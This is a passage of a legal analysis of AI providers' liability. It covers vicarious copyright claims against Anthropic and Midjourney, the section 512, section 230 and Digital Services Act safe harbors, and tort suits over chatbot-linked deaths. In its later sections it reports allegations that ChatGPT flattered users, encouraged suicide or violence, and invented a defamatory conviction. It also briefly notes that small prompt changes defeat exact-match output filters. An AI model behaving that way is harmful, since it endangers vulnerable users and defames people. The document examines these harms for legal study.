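Anthropic's *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) argued that the publishers' vicarious claim failed because they had not identified direct infringement by users and because Anthropic had no direct financial interest in any such infringement. In March 2025, Judge Lee accepted the first argument but not the second. When the publishers amended their complaint, Anthropic repeated only the financial-interest argument, to preserve it for appeal.

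Judge Lee rejected it again in October 2025. According to her opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the publishers alleged that Anthropic was paid whenever users requested their lyrics, and again whenever its interface for business customers produced them. They also alleged that Claude would be less popular and valuable without training text that included the lyrics. The judge found these allegations sufficient at that stage and thought it plausible that the lyrics drew customers.

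Judge Lee's ruling is compatible with the Fourth Circuit's. After a trial, the record companies lacked evidence that infringement brought Cox more money, while she had to assume that the publishers' allegations were true. Unlike Cox, Anthropic also allegedly earned money from individual requests. The publishers' other theory was weaker. A large body of text may well make Claude more useful, but lyrics are only a small part of that text, and many customers use Claude for work unrelated to songs.

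The publishers never took either theory to trial. On April 20, 2026, less than a month after *Cox*, they filed Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026), which covered the contributory and vicarious claims. They gave no reason and did not mention *Cox*. They had told Anthropic of the decision a day earlier, while the two sides were discussing Anthropic's upcoming motion for summary judgment. Anthropic had not agreed to the dismissal.

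Judge Lee did not rule on the merits of the claims. She explained in the *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that a plaintiff who wants to drop individual claims must amend the complaint. She also noticed that the publishers had made "nearly verbatim" vicarious allegations in a second lawsuit against Anthropic, and told the parties to discuss dropping that claim too. She later let the publishers withdraw it without prejudice, meaning they could bring it again, according to Wieduwilt's *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*.

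Wieduwilt attributes both withdrawals to *Cox*. Complete Music Update's *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues as publishers streamline Anthropic claims* (2026) also gives *Cox* as the likely reason, but discusses only the contributory claim. Although *Cox* is a good explanation for dropping that claim, the decision did not affect the vicarious claim, so it is a poor explanation for dropping both.

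The publishers may not have needed vicarious liability. Concord Music Group's *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed two days before *Cox*, argued that Anthropic itself had copied the songs, both in training Claude and in Claude's answers. If Anthropic made the copies in those answers, the publishers did not have to prove that any user infringed.

They may also have had little evidence that users infringed. In August, Anthropic argued that the complaint in the second lawsuit, which covers more than 20,000 songs, "lacks even a single example of any allegedly infringing output", quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026).

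### The studios' fallback against Midjourney

Disney and Universal have kept their vicarious claim. Disney and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document for the court, lists it alongside the contributory claim as a fallback. The vicarious claim became more important in July 2026, when Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claims. The studios replied that the motion does not address their vicarious theory, according to MLex. If they are right, they could lose the motion and still hold Midjourney liable for its subscribers' copying. They would then have to prove control, which looks fairly easy for a hosted service, and direct profit from flat subscriptions, which looks harder.

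### Whether vicarious liability will become the main route

The Supreme Court could have changed the vicarious liability test in *Cox* but declined to consider it. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the record companies asked the Court to review their loss on vicarious liability, while Cox asked it to review contributory liability, and the Court took only Cox's petition. That left the Fourth Circuit's vicarious liability ruling in place without endorsing it, so other appeals courts remain free to disagree.

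Vicarious liability now has advantages for copyright owners, who do not need internal messages that reveal a company's intent and do not face the dual-use defense. The doctrine also fits hosted models better than it fit internet access, because the provider handles each request and often charges by use. Choi (2025), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Third-Party Liability Copyright Doctrines*, argues that vicarious liability has clearer elements than contributory infringement and would encourage companies to prevent infringement. Choi was writing about platforms that host AI-generated content, but the argument also applies to companies that generate it.

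The elements are less clear for AI than Choi suggests, since courts have not decided how good a filter must be or how much a character must contribute to a service's appeal. Providers could also weaken a claim by changing how they charge, for example by replacing per-request fees with flat subscriptions. A court that shares the *Cox* majority's reluctance to expand secondary liability might read the profit requirement strictly.

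The owner must still prove that users infringed. Test prompts typed by the owner's lawyers may not count, and some users will have a fair use defense. A direct liability claim avoids this problem and can use much of the same evidence. If the studios show that Midjourney decides what its model can draw and makes each picture on its own servers, that evidence also strongly supports finding that Midjourney is the copier. Vicarious liability would then matter most when a court finds that the user made the copy but the provider could have stopped it, such as when a subscriber uploads a still of Darth Vader and asks the model to add a surfboard.

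## Safe harbors for intermediaries

A *safe harbor* is a statutory rule that can shield an intermediary, such as a web host or a forum, from liability it would otherwise have for other people's material. According to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023), the legislators who wrote these rules in the 1990s feared that treating an online service like a publisher would hold back new services. They therefore decided that a service should be liable only after an actual breach, for instance once it knew about illegal material.

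Three statutes matter most for AI. Two are American and are usually called by their section numbers.

| | Section 512 (US) | Section 230 (US) | Digital Services Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Copyright infringement | Most claims over content, such as defamation, but not federal copyright claims | Most claims over illegal content |
| Protection | No damages, and only limited injunctions | No liability as the publisher or speaker | No liability, though courts can order the company to stop |
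| Main conditions | Removal after notice; a policy against repeat infringers | No duty to remove anything after a complaint | For hosts, removal after learning of illegal content |

All three protect companies that handle other people's material, and none was written for companies whose software composes the material at a user's request.

### The four functions in section 512

Section 512 of the Copyright Act is the 1998 safe harbor that the justices discussed in *Cox*. It covers almost any online service, but only while the service performs one of four functions. Under the statutory text published by GovInfo, a company that qualifies is not liable for "monetary relief" for either direct or secondary infringement. The safe harbor is only a defense, and because *Cox* made contributory claims harder to win, it matters most against direct and vicarious claims.

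Lee and colleagues compared each function with generative AI and concluded that none is likely to fit in most cases:

1. **Transmission.** An internet provider is protected when it passes along material that a user sends, without selecting or changing it. A model's whole purpose is to change and combine what it was trained on.
2. **Caching.** A network can keep a temporary copy of a web page after one user requests it, so that the next user gets it faster. A model takes in its training material before any user has requested anything.
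3. **Storage.** A site such as YouTube can store what its users upload.
4. **Search.** A search engine can link to infringing material on other sites. A trained model usually contains what it learned and doesn't send users elsewhere.

Some AI services perform one of these functions part of the time. When Perplexity's answer engine links to a page that turns out to be pirated, the safe harbor for search may protect the link, but that protection doesn't automatically extend to the paragraphs the engine writes above it.

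### Notice, takedown and repeat infringers

A company that stores users' material must meet several conditions to qualify for a safe harbor, as the Second Circuit's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.* (2026) illustrates. Shutterstock sells licenses to photographs that its contributors upload. Three contributors uploaded 337 of Elliot McGucken's photographs without permission, and Shutterstock licensed 165 of them for a total of $2,131.60.

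McGucken sent a takedown notice about one picture. A notice must identify the copyrighted work and give the location of the infringing copy. Shutterstock removed the picture from the two addresses in the notice within four days, which the court considered fast enough. The company had no duty to guess that McGucken's other photographs were also on the site. Without a notice, it had to act only if it knew of a specific infringement or knew facts that would make one obvious to a reasonable person.

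Shutterstock also had to adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. The court adopted the Ninth Circuit's standard, under which a company must cut off users who "repeatedly or blatantly infringe copyright" but does not have to catch all of them. McGucken had shown only that Shutterstock, which has millions of contributors, failed to cut off one such user.

A company that hosts an AI model could easily adopt a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, but finding the infringers is harder. Lin and Guan (2025) point out in *From safe harbours to AI harbours* that anyone can look through Shutterstock's catalog, but a chatbot delivers its answers privately, so copyright owners rarely see anything to complain about. It is also unclear whom the policy should cover. A student who asks for a love song and gets something close to Taylor Swift's might do so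 three times without noticing, and closing the student's account would not fix the model.

### Storage "at the direction of a user"

The storage safe harbor applies only to infringement that occurs "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". In a case involving Shutterstock, the court ruled that a company loses this protection if it applies its own aesthetic, editorial or marketing judgment to each upload, though it may screen for pornography or obvious infringement. Shutterstock's staff looked at every picture before accepting it, and the company had not yet proved that it met the storage condition.

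The evidence was mixed. Reviewers spent only 10 to 20 seconds on each picture and accepted about 93% of them, but they might accept a blurry photograph if it was "a really unique shot". The Second Circuit sent the case back for a factfinder to decide whether their review amounted to curating a collection.

Shutterstock may lose safe harbor protection for choosing among photographs that other people took. Midjourney seems even further from the safe harbor because its model makes the pictures itself.

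Midjourney could answer that the court was concerned about human judgment, and that no employee chooses anything when the model generates an image. Courts have also let video sites convert and copy uploads automatically without losing safe harbor protection. But those sites' software starts with a user's file and makes it easier to watch. Midjourney has nothing to store until its model has generated the image, and the copyright owner is objecting to that step.

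Using automation did not protect Amazon at an early stage of a lawsuit by the retailer Williams-Sonoma. According to *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), Amazon's algorithms had selected the copyrighted material it displayed, and a federal court in California was not convinced that a user had directed the storage. The ruling does not bind other courts.

The storage safe harbor fits an AI company better when the user supplies the file. If a subscriber uploads a still from a film, Midjourney stores it at the subscriber's direction, but it is more doubtful that the same is true of the edited version. A website where people post models they have trained also looks like an ordinary host. A public gallery of subscribers' pictures is harder to classify. Under *McGucken*, Midjourney would probably lose protection for any picture its staff picked for artistic merit. Even a gallery compiled automatically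 might not qualify, because the safe harbor excludes a company that profits directly from infringement and has "substantial influence" over what users do.

### Taking down a picture the model can make again

Suppose a court applied section 512 to an image generator, and Disney sent a notice about one picture of Elsa from *Frozen*. Deleting the file would not stop the model from drawing her again. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a notice to a generative system as "a notice against future generations", which may all differ from each other and resemble the original in different ways.

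The company could also filter prompts and outputs. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* considers output filtering the most likely form of takedown, but reports that small changes to a prompt could defeat exact-match filters. Changing the model itself is harder. Retraining without the offending pictures could be extremely expensive, and Lee and colleagues warn that adjusting a model to avoid Elsa might also stop it from generating other cartoon characters with blond hair and blue dresses, such as Alice in Wonderland and Cinderella at the ball.

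A provider would prefer to treat a notice as covering only the exact picture, or only the prompt that produced it. Lee and colleagues think this takes the comparison with web hosts too literally, because a host deals with copies of a fixed file. They would also require the provider to prevent similar outputs. They based this duty on *Napster*, whose knowledge test is no longer good law after *Cox*, but their point about similar outputs would still matter to a legislature writing a takedown rule for AI.

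None of this would reach the copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Section 230 and information from someone else

Congress passed section 230 in 1996, partly to reverse a New York ruling that an online service had become a publisher by moderating its message boards. The statute bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a lie about a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the person who posted it but not Meta, even if Meta ignored a complaint.

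A chatbot on a company's servers almost certainly counts as an online service for this purpose. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, are less sure about a model running offline on someone's own computer. They add that a developer could probably make such a model count by giving it a trivial online function, such as checking the time.

The harder issue is whether the information came from "another" provider. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A post can therefore have two providers, and a company that is one of them has no immunity for that post.

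The leading case on when a website loses immunity by helping to develop unlawful content is the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*. Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to give their preferences on the same points for a housemate. The court held that the company was not immune for these questions, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law, because it had helped develop the unlawful content. The company was immune for what users wrote in an open-ended "Additional Comments" box.

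Under the resulting *material-contribution test*, a company loses immunity only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In the court's example, an editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message stays immune, but one who deletes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a work of art loses immunity, because the deletion creates the libel.

### Four answers about a dentist

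A blog might falsely report that a dentist was convicted of fraud. A chatbot could become involved in at least four ways, and Henderson and colleagues' analysis suggests that the result depends on where the falsehood came from.

A company whose chatbot quotes a blog word for word is probably immune from liability for the quotation. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Google was immune from liability for the short extracts under its search results. But a quotation can still create a new falsehood. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical website's list of things *not* to do.

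When a chatbot accurately summarizes a blog post that lies about a dentist, the lie came from the blog, and the chatbot's provider can compare itself to a search engine. If the post instead said that a court had acquitted the dentist and the summary reports a conviction, the provider is in the position of an editor who makes a sentence defamatory by deleting the word "not". Summaries that combine several sources will be harder to judge, because a court would have to trace the harmful statement to one of them. A link to the source could make an inaccurate summary more harmful by lending authority to a claim that the source never made.

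**The chatbot invents the conviction.** The model produces the accusation because it is a statistically likely continuation of the text. An early version of ChatGPT falsely reported that a court had found Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the article, liable for stealing trade secrets. Lemley has written about trade secrets, which may be why the model made the connection. Immunity is least likely here because no one else provided the false statement.

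Suppose a patient falsely writes that a dentist is a convicted fraudster and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar. The lie is the patient's, so the chatbot's provider should stay immune if the model only corrects the grammar. The provider should not be immune for a new sentence, added by the model, claiming that the dentist also injured people.

The closest ruling to this last example is *Bouck v. Meta*, which a federal court in California decided in March 2026. Investors had lost money in a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares. The fraudsters advertised on Facebook and Instagram and allegedly used Meta's Advantage+ Creative, an AI tool that turns an advertiser's message into several versions with new text and pictures. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool needed "inspiration from the scammers", but held that the wording it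 added was "still the creation of Meta" and refused to dismiss the case under section 230 (Eric Goldman, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026).

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over a similar scheme. The plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had shown the advertisements to more people. Section 230 protected Meta because the fraudsters had written everything themselves.

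Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the *Bouck* ruling unprecedented because no court in the Ninth Circuit had previously let a claim proceed on the theory that a platform created an unlawful advertisement through its AI tool. Goldman suggests that the ruling could be read to deny the safe harbor to anything new that a model writes. A narrower reading fits *Roommates* better. It would deny the safe harbor when the tool writes some of the false statements, as the investors alleged, but not when it merely makes a scammer's promises more grammatical.

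In June, Seeborg still dismissed the investors' case because a federal statute bars certain state-law suits over false statements that led people to buy securities. Their argument that Meta had helped write the advertisements, which had defeated its section 230 defense, also brought the case within that statute. Another judge in the same court dismissed two similar suits in July.

### The case for immunity

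Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak (2023), in *Provider Liability for Generative AI Companies*, suggest that section 230 may protect outputs that derive entirely from other people's information. Both were affiliated with Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. They compare ChatGPT to the "Additional Comments" box in *Roommates*, arguing that the user decides what to ask and the answer consists of material that other people put on the web, even if the model has transformed it.

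This argument works reasonably well for a quotation or a faithful summary, but it is much weaker for the invented conviction. The dentist is suing over an accusation that appears nowhere on the web, even though each of its words does. In addition, the comments box displayed what users had typed, whereas a user who asks ChatGPT about a dentist supplies only a name.

A better argument for immunity is that companies could otherwise be penalized for trying to improve their models. Henderson and colleagues point out that a company that repeats objectionable material from the web verbatim may be immune, while one that pays people to train its model to avoid such material looks more like an author and may lose its immunity. Copyright law creates the opposite incentive, since a system that sticks closely to its sources has a weaker fair use defense. Henderson and colleagues propose interpreting another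 part of section 230, which protects good-faith removal of objectionable material, so that a company is no worse off for having tried to remove falsehoods. They don't conclude that all AI output should be immune.

Former Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote section 230, thinks it does not cover AI output, according to Reason. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court argument in 2023. He said that AI now writes poetry and polemics, and that such content goes beyond selecting or analyzing what others have written and "is not protected".

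AI companies have been cautious about asking courts to decide whether section 230 protects them. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, did not raise section 230 when families sued it over harm to teenagers, according to Fortune (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests this is because a company that can win on other grounds has little to gain from a ruling that might take the protection away from everyone. Plaintiffs also try to avoid the statute by claiming that a chatbot is a badly designed product. A July 2026 summary of an article by two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson reports that courts have become more reluctant to apply section 230 to generative AI, at least on motions to dismiss.

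Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in 2023, would have settled the question by denying AI companies that immunity, but it did not pass in that Congress. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, requires platforms for user-generated content to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from a person shown in them without consent. Because this requirement applies to platforms where the images are posted, it may not apply to a service that only generates them.

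### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 kept three liability exemptions that had been in EU law since 2000. A *conduit*, such as an internet provider, is exempt if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the information. A *caching* service is exempt for temporary copies that make later transmission more efficient, if it leaves the information unchanged. A *host* is exempt for what its users ask it to store, as long as it does not know of illegal content, or acts quickly to remove the content once it does.

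AI answers fit the first two exemptions badly, as they do the American equivalents, because the model changes the material. The hosting exemption is more promising. It should cover the files a user uploads to a chatbot, and perhaps a custom chatbot that one user writes and others can try. For it to cover the answers themselves, the provider would have to argue that they are the user's information because the user's prompt produced them. The Act's preamble makes this difficult, because it denies the exemptions for information that comes from the service itself, and for a service that goes beyond neutral, technical processing and takes an active role that gives it knowledge or control of the information.

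AI search is harder to classify. The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", which could include a written answer with links. But the Act does not assign search engines to any of its three exemptions, and its preamble leaves services to be classified case by case. An AI search service could therefore have a search engine's duties, which for the largest services include assessing risks to society, without being exempt from liability for the text it composes. A newspaper that runs a comments section is in much the same position, though a provider might reasonably object to being an intermediary for one purpose and an author for another.

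The Act also prohibits governments and courts from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they carry or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity. They can still issue more specific orders. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), which concerned insults to an Austrian politician, the EU's highest court held that a national court could order Facebook to remove identical posts, and also equivalent ones if Facebook did not have to assess each one independently.

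If the same approach applied to chatbots, a court could order a provider to stop repeating a particular accusation against the dentist, since software can search for the name and the alleged crime. An order to prevent every infringing picture of a Disney character would be much closer to general monitoring, because someone would have to judge which pictures are parodies. But the prohibition on general monitoring may not protect chatbot providers, because it covers only intermediaries. If a chatbot's answers are the provider's own information, a court could treat checking them as ordinary quality control.

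European law is clearer than American law about companies that voluntarily look for illegal content. Under the Digital Services Act, an intermediary does not lose its exemption from liability merely because it does this in good faith. The rule helps only companies that already qualify for an exemption. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems directly, leaves these liability rules unchanged.

### Proposals for an AI safe harbor

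Lin and Guan would write a new safe harbor for copyright because the old one assumes a passive intermediary and a stable file. Each company would have duties suited to its role, according to Lin and Guan's summary:

- **Data suppliers** would disclose where their material came from.
- **Model developers** would curate their training data, reduce the model's tendency to memorize works, and watermark its output.
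- **Deployers** would filter outputs, handle complaints and deal with repeat infringers.

A new "AI Division" of the US Copyright Office would certify companies, audit them and approve technical standards developed with the industry. A company that met its duties would receive immunity. Dividing the duties this way would solve one problem with applying section 512 to open-weight models, because the developer would not have to filter outputs it never sees.

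Henderson and colleagues propose a safe harbor for false statements. Because defamation law often depends on a speaker's state of mind, which a model does not have, they would judge the design of the system instead and protect a company that followed accepted practices for reducing falsehoods. Those practices might include using human feedback in training, correcting persistent errors after a complaint, and limiting what a model can say on sensitive subjects such as medicine. A search engine, for example, should not rely purely on generated text when it claims to report what is on the web.

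A safe harbor appeals to providers because it offers certainty. Anthropic's lyrics filters became evidence against it in the music publishers' lawsuit, whereas under either proposal a good filter would help protect the company that built it. But *Cox*, which came after both proposals, gave providers less reason to pay for audits and watermarks in exchange for immunity from copyright claims. The new safe harbor would be worth joining only if it protected companies against direct and vicarious claims, the ones copyright owners will be least willing to give up.

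Copyright owners would have reason to resist a safe harbor for AI companies that use certified filters. If a certified filter missed 1 request in 100, the owner would bear the loss from that one. Disney could probably get its characters onto every company's filter list, but an illustrator whose work no filter recognized would lose the right to damages and gain very little.

Setting standards is also difficult. Section 512 already requires companies to accommodate "standard technical measures" for protecting copyrighted works, but a measure qualifies only if it came from a broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers. In *McGucken*, the photographer could not show that even a digital photograph's metadata met this definition. An AI Division could approve standards without waiting for a consensus, but it would have to judge techniques that change every few months. Expensive certification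 could also favor large companies, which was one of Goodyear's objections to automatic liability.

People could misuse a procedure for reporting AI falsehoods to suppress true statements. They already misuse copyright notices to remove lawful material, and a dentist with a conviction would have an incentive to report an accurate statement about it as an AI error. Henderson and colleagues accept that the system would need protection against unsupported complaints. They also worry that a company under too much pressure would train its model to say only pleasant things about people.

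Lin and Guan argue that the EU, Britain and Hong Kong could adapt their model. An academic draft of a Chinese AI law would also strengthen the safe harbor for generative AI services, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules*. Kretschmer and colleagues prefer to rely on liability. They think a company whose system breaks the law should have to know what data went into that system and how to retrain it to fix the problem. That would give providers a reason to keep good records without an official certifying them in advance, but providers would still be liable for mistakes they had tried hard to prevent.

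## Injury, defamation and abuse: secondary liability outside copyright

A safe harbor matters only if someone has a valid claim against the provider. Outside copyright, most such claims come from tort law, which lets people sue over private wrongs such as fraud, assault and carelessness. Tort law's counterpart to contributory liability is aiding and abetting, the rule that Justice Sotomayor wanted to keep in *Cox*. But people who sue AI companies over injuries seldom rely on it, and usually allege instead that the provider itself did something wrong.

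### The burglar's bookkeeper and the nightclub attack

American courts often start with section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Under section 876(b), a person is liable for someone else's wrong if they know the other person is breaching a duty and give them "substantial assistance or encouragement".

The leading case is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton lived for five years with Bernard Welch, who had no job, went out most evenings and came home with antiques and jewelry. He melted some of the metal into ingots in their garage. Hamilton kept the books, took buyers' checks in her own name and falsified her tax returns. During one burglary, Welch killed Michael Halberstam.

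Hamilton was not there and did not know about the killing, but a federal appeals court held her liable for it. She knew that Welch was committing some kind of property crime, she helped turn what he stole into usable money, and violence is a foreseeable risk of burglary. The court required a wrongful act by the person helped, a general awareness by the helper of having a role in something unlawful, and knowing and substantial assistance. To decide whether help was substantial, it looked at six factors:

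- the nature of the wrong
- the amount of help
- whether the helper was present
- the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer
- the helper's state of mind
- how long the help lasted

Forty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this framework to social media in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal terrorism statute because ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms, allegedly with the companies' knowledge.

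The Court ruled unanimously against the family. The family had shown that ISIS committed a wrong and that the companies were generally aware of their role, but not that the companies knowingly and substantially assisted the attack. The Court treated knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, so that someone who gives little help is liable only on strong proof of intent, while direct and extraordinary help makes intent easier to infer. The companies had given ISIS the same service as everyone else, their recommendation algorithms appeared "agnostic" about content, and the family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms. That left only the companies' failure to remove ISIS, and the Court found no duty to cut off customers who misuse a service.

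The Court said a company might still be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold a terrorist group something especially dangerous. Its example was a drug distributor that mailed a customer far more morphine than any normal practice would need.

*Taamneh* interpreted a federal statute, but state law governs most claims over fraud or violence. State courts therefore don't have to follow *Taamneh*, though many judges will probably find it persuasive because it draws heavily on ordinary tort cases.

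### A chatbot that writes for a fraudster

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an email that looks like a bank notice, then uses it to steal a retiree's savings. The user has committed fraud. The provider knows that some of its millions of users are fraudsters, but under *Taamneh* that general knowledge would not make it liable for this theft. The provider dealt with the user at arm's length, and probably no employee saw the request.

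The retiree does have an argument that the nightclub victim's family lacked, because the chatbot wrote the fraudster's email, while Twitter carried messages that ISIS wrote. Writing the email is more direct help, so the retiree should need less proof of intent. The Court also listed "advising" among the ways to take part in a wrong, and much of what a chatbot provides is advice.

The retiree must still show that the provider knew something about the fraud. No court appears to have settled whether a company knows about information that only its model has processed, a question also raised by Anthropic's lyrics filters. Since aiding and abetting requires conscious participation, a court following *Taamneh* would probably look for a person at the company who knew about the fraud.

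If a provider's security staff reviewed an account, concluded that it was producing scam emails and left it open, the provider would be helping someone it knew to be a fraudster with every later email. It could still argue that it had no duty to cut off customers, but it would have done more than fail to act.

A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If OpenAI did not know, an aiding-and-abetting claim fails, but a negligence claim might survive because it depends partly on what a careful company would have foreseen.

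### Suing over the provider's own fault

Plaintiffs in injury cases mostly claim both negligence and *product liability*, under which a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product. A product can be defective because its design is unreasonably dangerous (a *design defect*) or because the maker did not warn people about a risk they would not have expected (a *failure to warn*).

Suicide cases show why these claims attract plaintiffs. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Adam had not wronged anyone else, so there was no wrong for OpenAI to aid. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* has seven counts, beginning with strict liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by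 Their Chatbots* (2026), the strict liability theory is that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

The parents of Zane Shamblin, who also died in 2025, added a claim that OpenAI deliberately aided and encouraged suicide, according to McGuireWoods (2025). California treats deliberately helping someone to commit suicide as a crime in itself, so the helper is responsible for their own act, even though the claim resembles secondary liability. The claim is harder to prove than negligence because the family must show that OpenAI acted deliberately.

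Plaintiffs allege the provider's own fault even when the user plainly wronged someone. In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after long conversations with ChatGPT. Both estates allege defective design, failure to warn and negligence, Courthouse News reports, though hers could have tried to show that OpenAI aided a killing. A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's case while Adams's estate sues in state court.

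### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability traditionally covers physical goods, so an AI company may argue that it provides a service or publishes words. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the design and warning claims proceed.

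Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. Bosman, Park and Robinson, in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, read the decision as treating the app as a product where the claims concern the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reads it similarly. But Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The case settled before the court reached the merits, so the ruling shows little more than that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss.

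A missing age check is easy to classify as a matter of design rather than ideas, but the distinction is harder to draw when the alleged defect is the conversation itself. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father, sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. The suit blames ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI could call this a complaint about ideas, and Habib could reply that the design failed to recognize a child in distress.

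Other families have focused on features. The petition in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) objects to ChatGPT's humanlike mannerisms, its tendency to flatter and agree with users, and its memory, which stores intimate details. OpenAI made these choices before any particular conversation, so they look more like the design of a car.

A plaintiff can also avoid the problem by relying on negligence, which does not require a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. That verdict is encouraging for chatbot plaintiffs, although social media companies did not write the posts their users saw.

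In the Character.AI cases, plaintiffs accuse Google of aiding and abetting alleged wrongdoing by Character.AI, the AI provider. Anderson Kill describes claims that Google knowingly provided computing infrastructure and investment to Character.AI despite known risks. Microsoft is similarly accused of helping OpenAI infringe copyright. The *Garcia* judge let the claim against Google proceed too.

### Where the cases stand

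No court has ruled in *Raine* on whether OpenAI is liable. In February 2026 a judge combined it with 11 other California cases for joint management and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. Adam's father had opposed the move. By December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No jury appears to have decided any of the cases.

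Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, after Florida sued it in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety, especially to parents, and did not deliver it. A state that proves such a deception does not have to show that any user committed a wrong.

### "He broke the terms of use"

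In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI also argued that Adam had violated its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to ThePrint.

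Breaking the terms does not automatically defeat the family's claims. A manufacturer can usually defend itself against a product liability claim by showing that the misuse was not reasonably foreseeable. But OpenAI wrote rules about minors and about evading safeguards because it expected some people to break them. The terms are therefore evidence that it foresaw the conduct, even if they also show that it tried to discourage it. Minors can also generally cancel their contracts.

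The argument is stronger against an adult who spent hours defeating a safeguard after clear warnings. It is weakest against someone like Suzanne Adams, if she is suing only as a victim of another person's use, because her son could not give up her rights in his agreement with OpenAI.

### Comparative fault and intervening cause

A user's conduct can also reduce what the provider owes. Under *comparative fault*, a jury gives each responsible person a percentage of the blame. California applies this to strict product liability as well as negligence.

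Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells Ana that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the fumes damage her lungs. Her losses are $200,000: $120,000 in medical bills and lost wages, and $80,000 for pain. The jury puts 70% of the fault on the provider and 30% on Ana, who ignored a warning on one of the bottles. She collects $140,000. If the jury had put 60% on Ana, she would still collect $80,000 in California. In Florida, a person more than half to blame now generally recovers nothing for negligence.

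The result is different if the fumes injure Ana's roommate, who did nothing wrong. With the original percentages, California law lets the roommate collect all $120,000 of the financial losses from the provider, but only 70% of the $80,000 for pain. The provider pays $176,000 and can try to recover Ana's share of the financial losses from her. The roommate has to collect the other $24,000 from Ana, who may be unable to pay.

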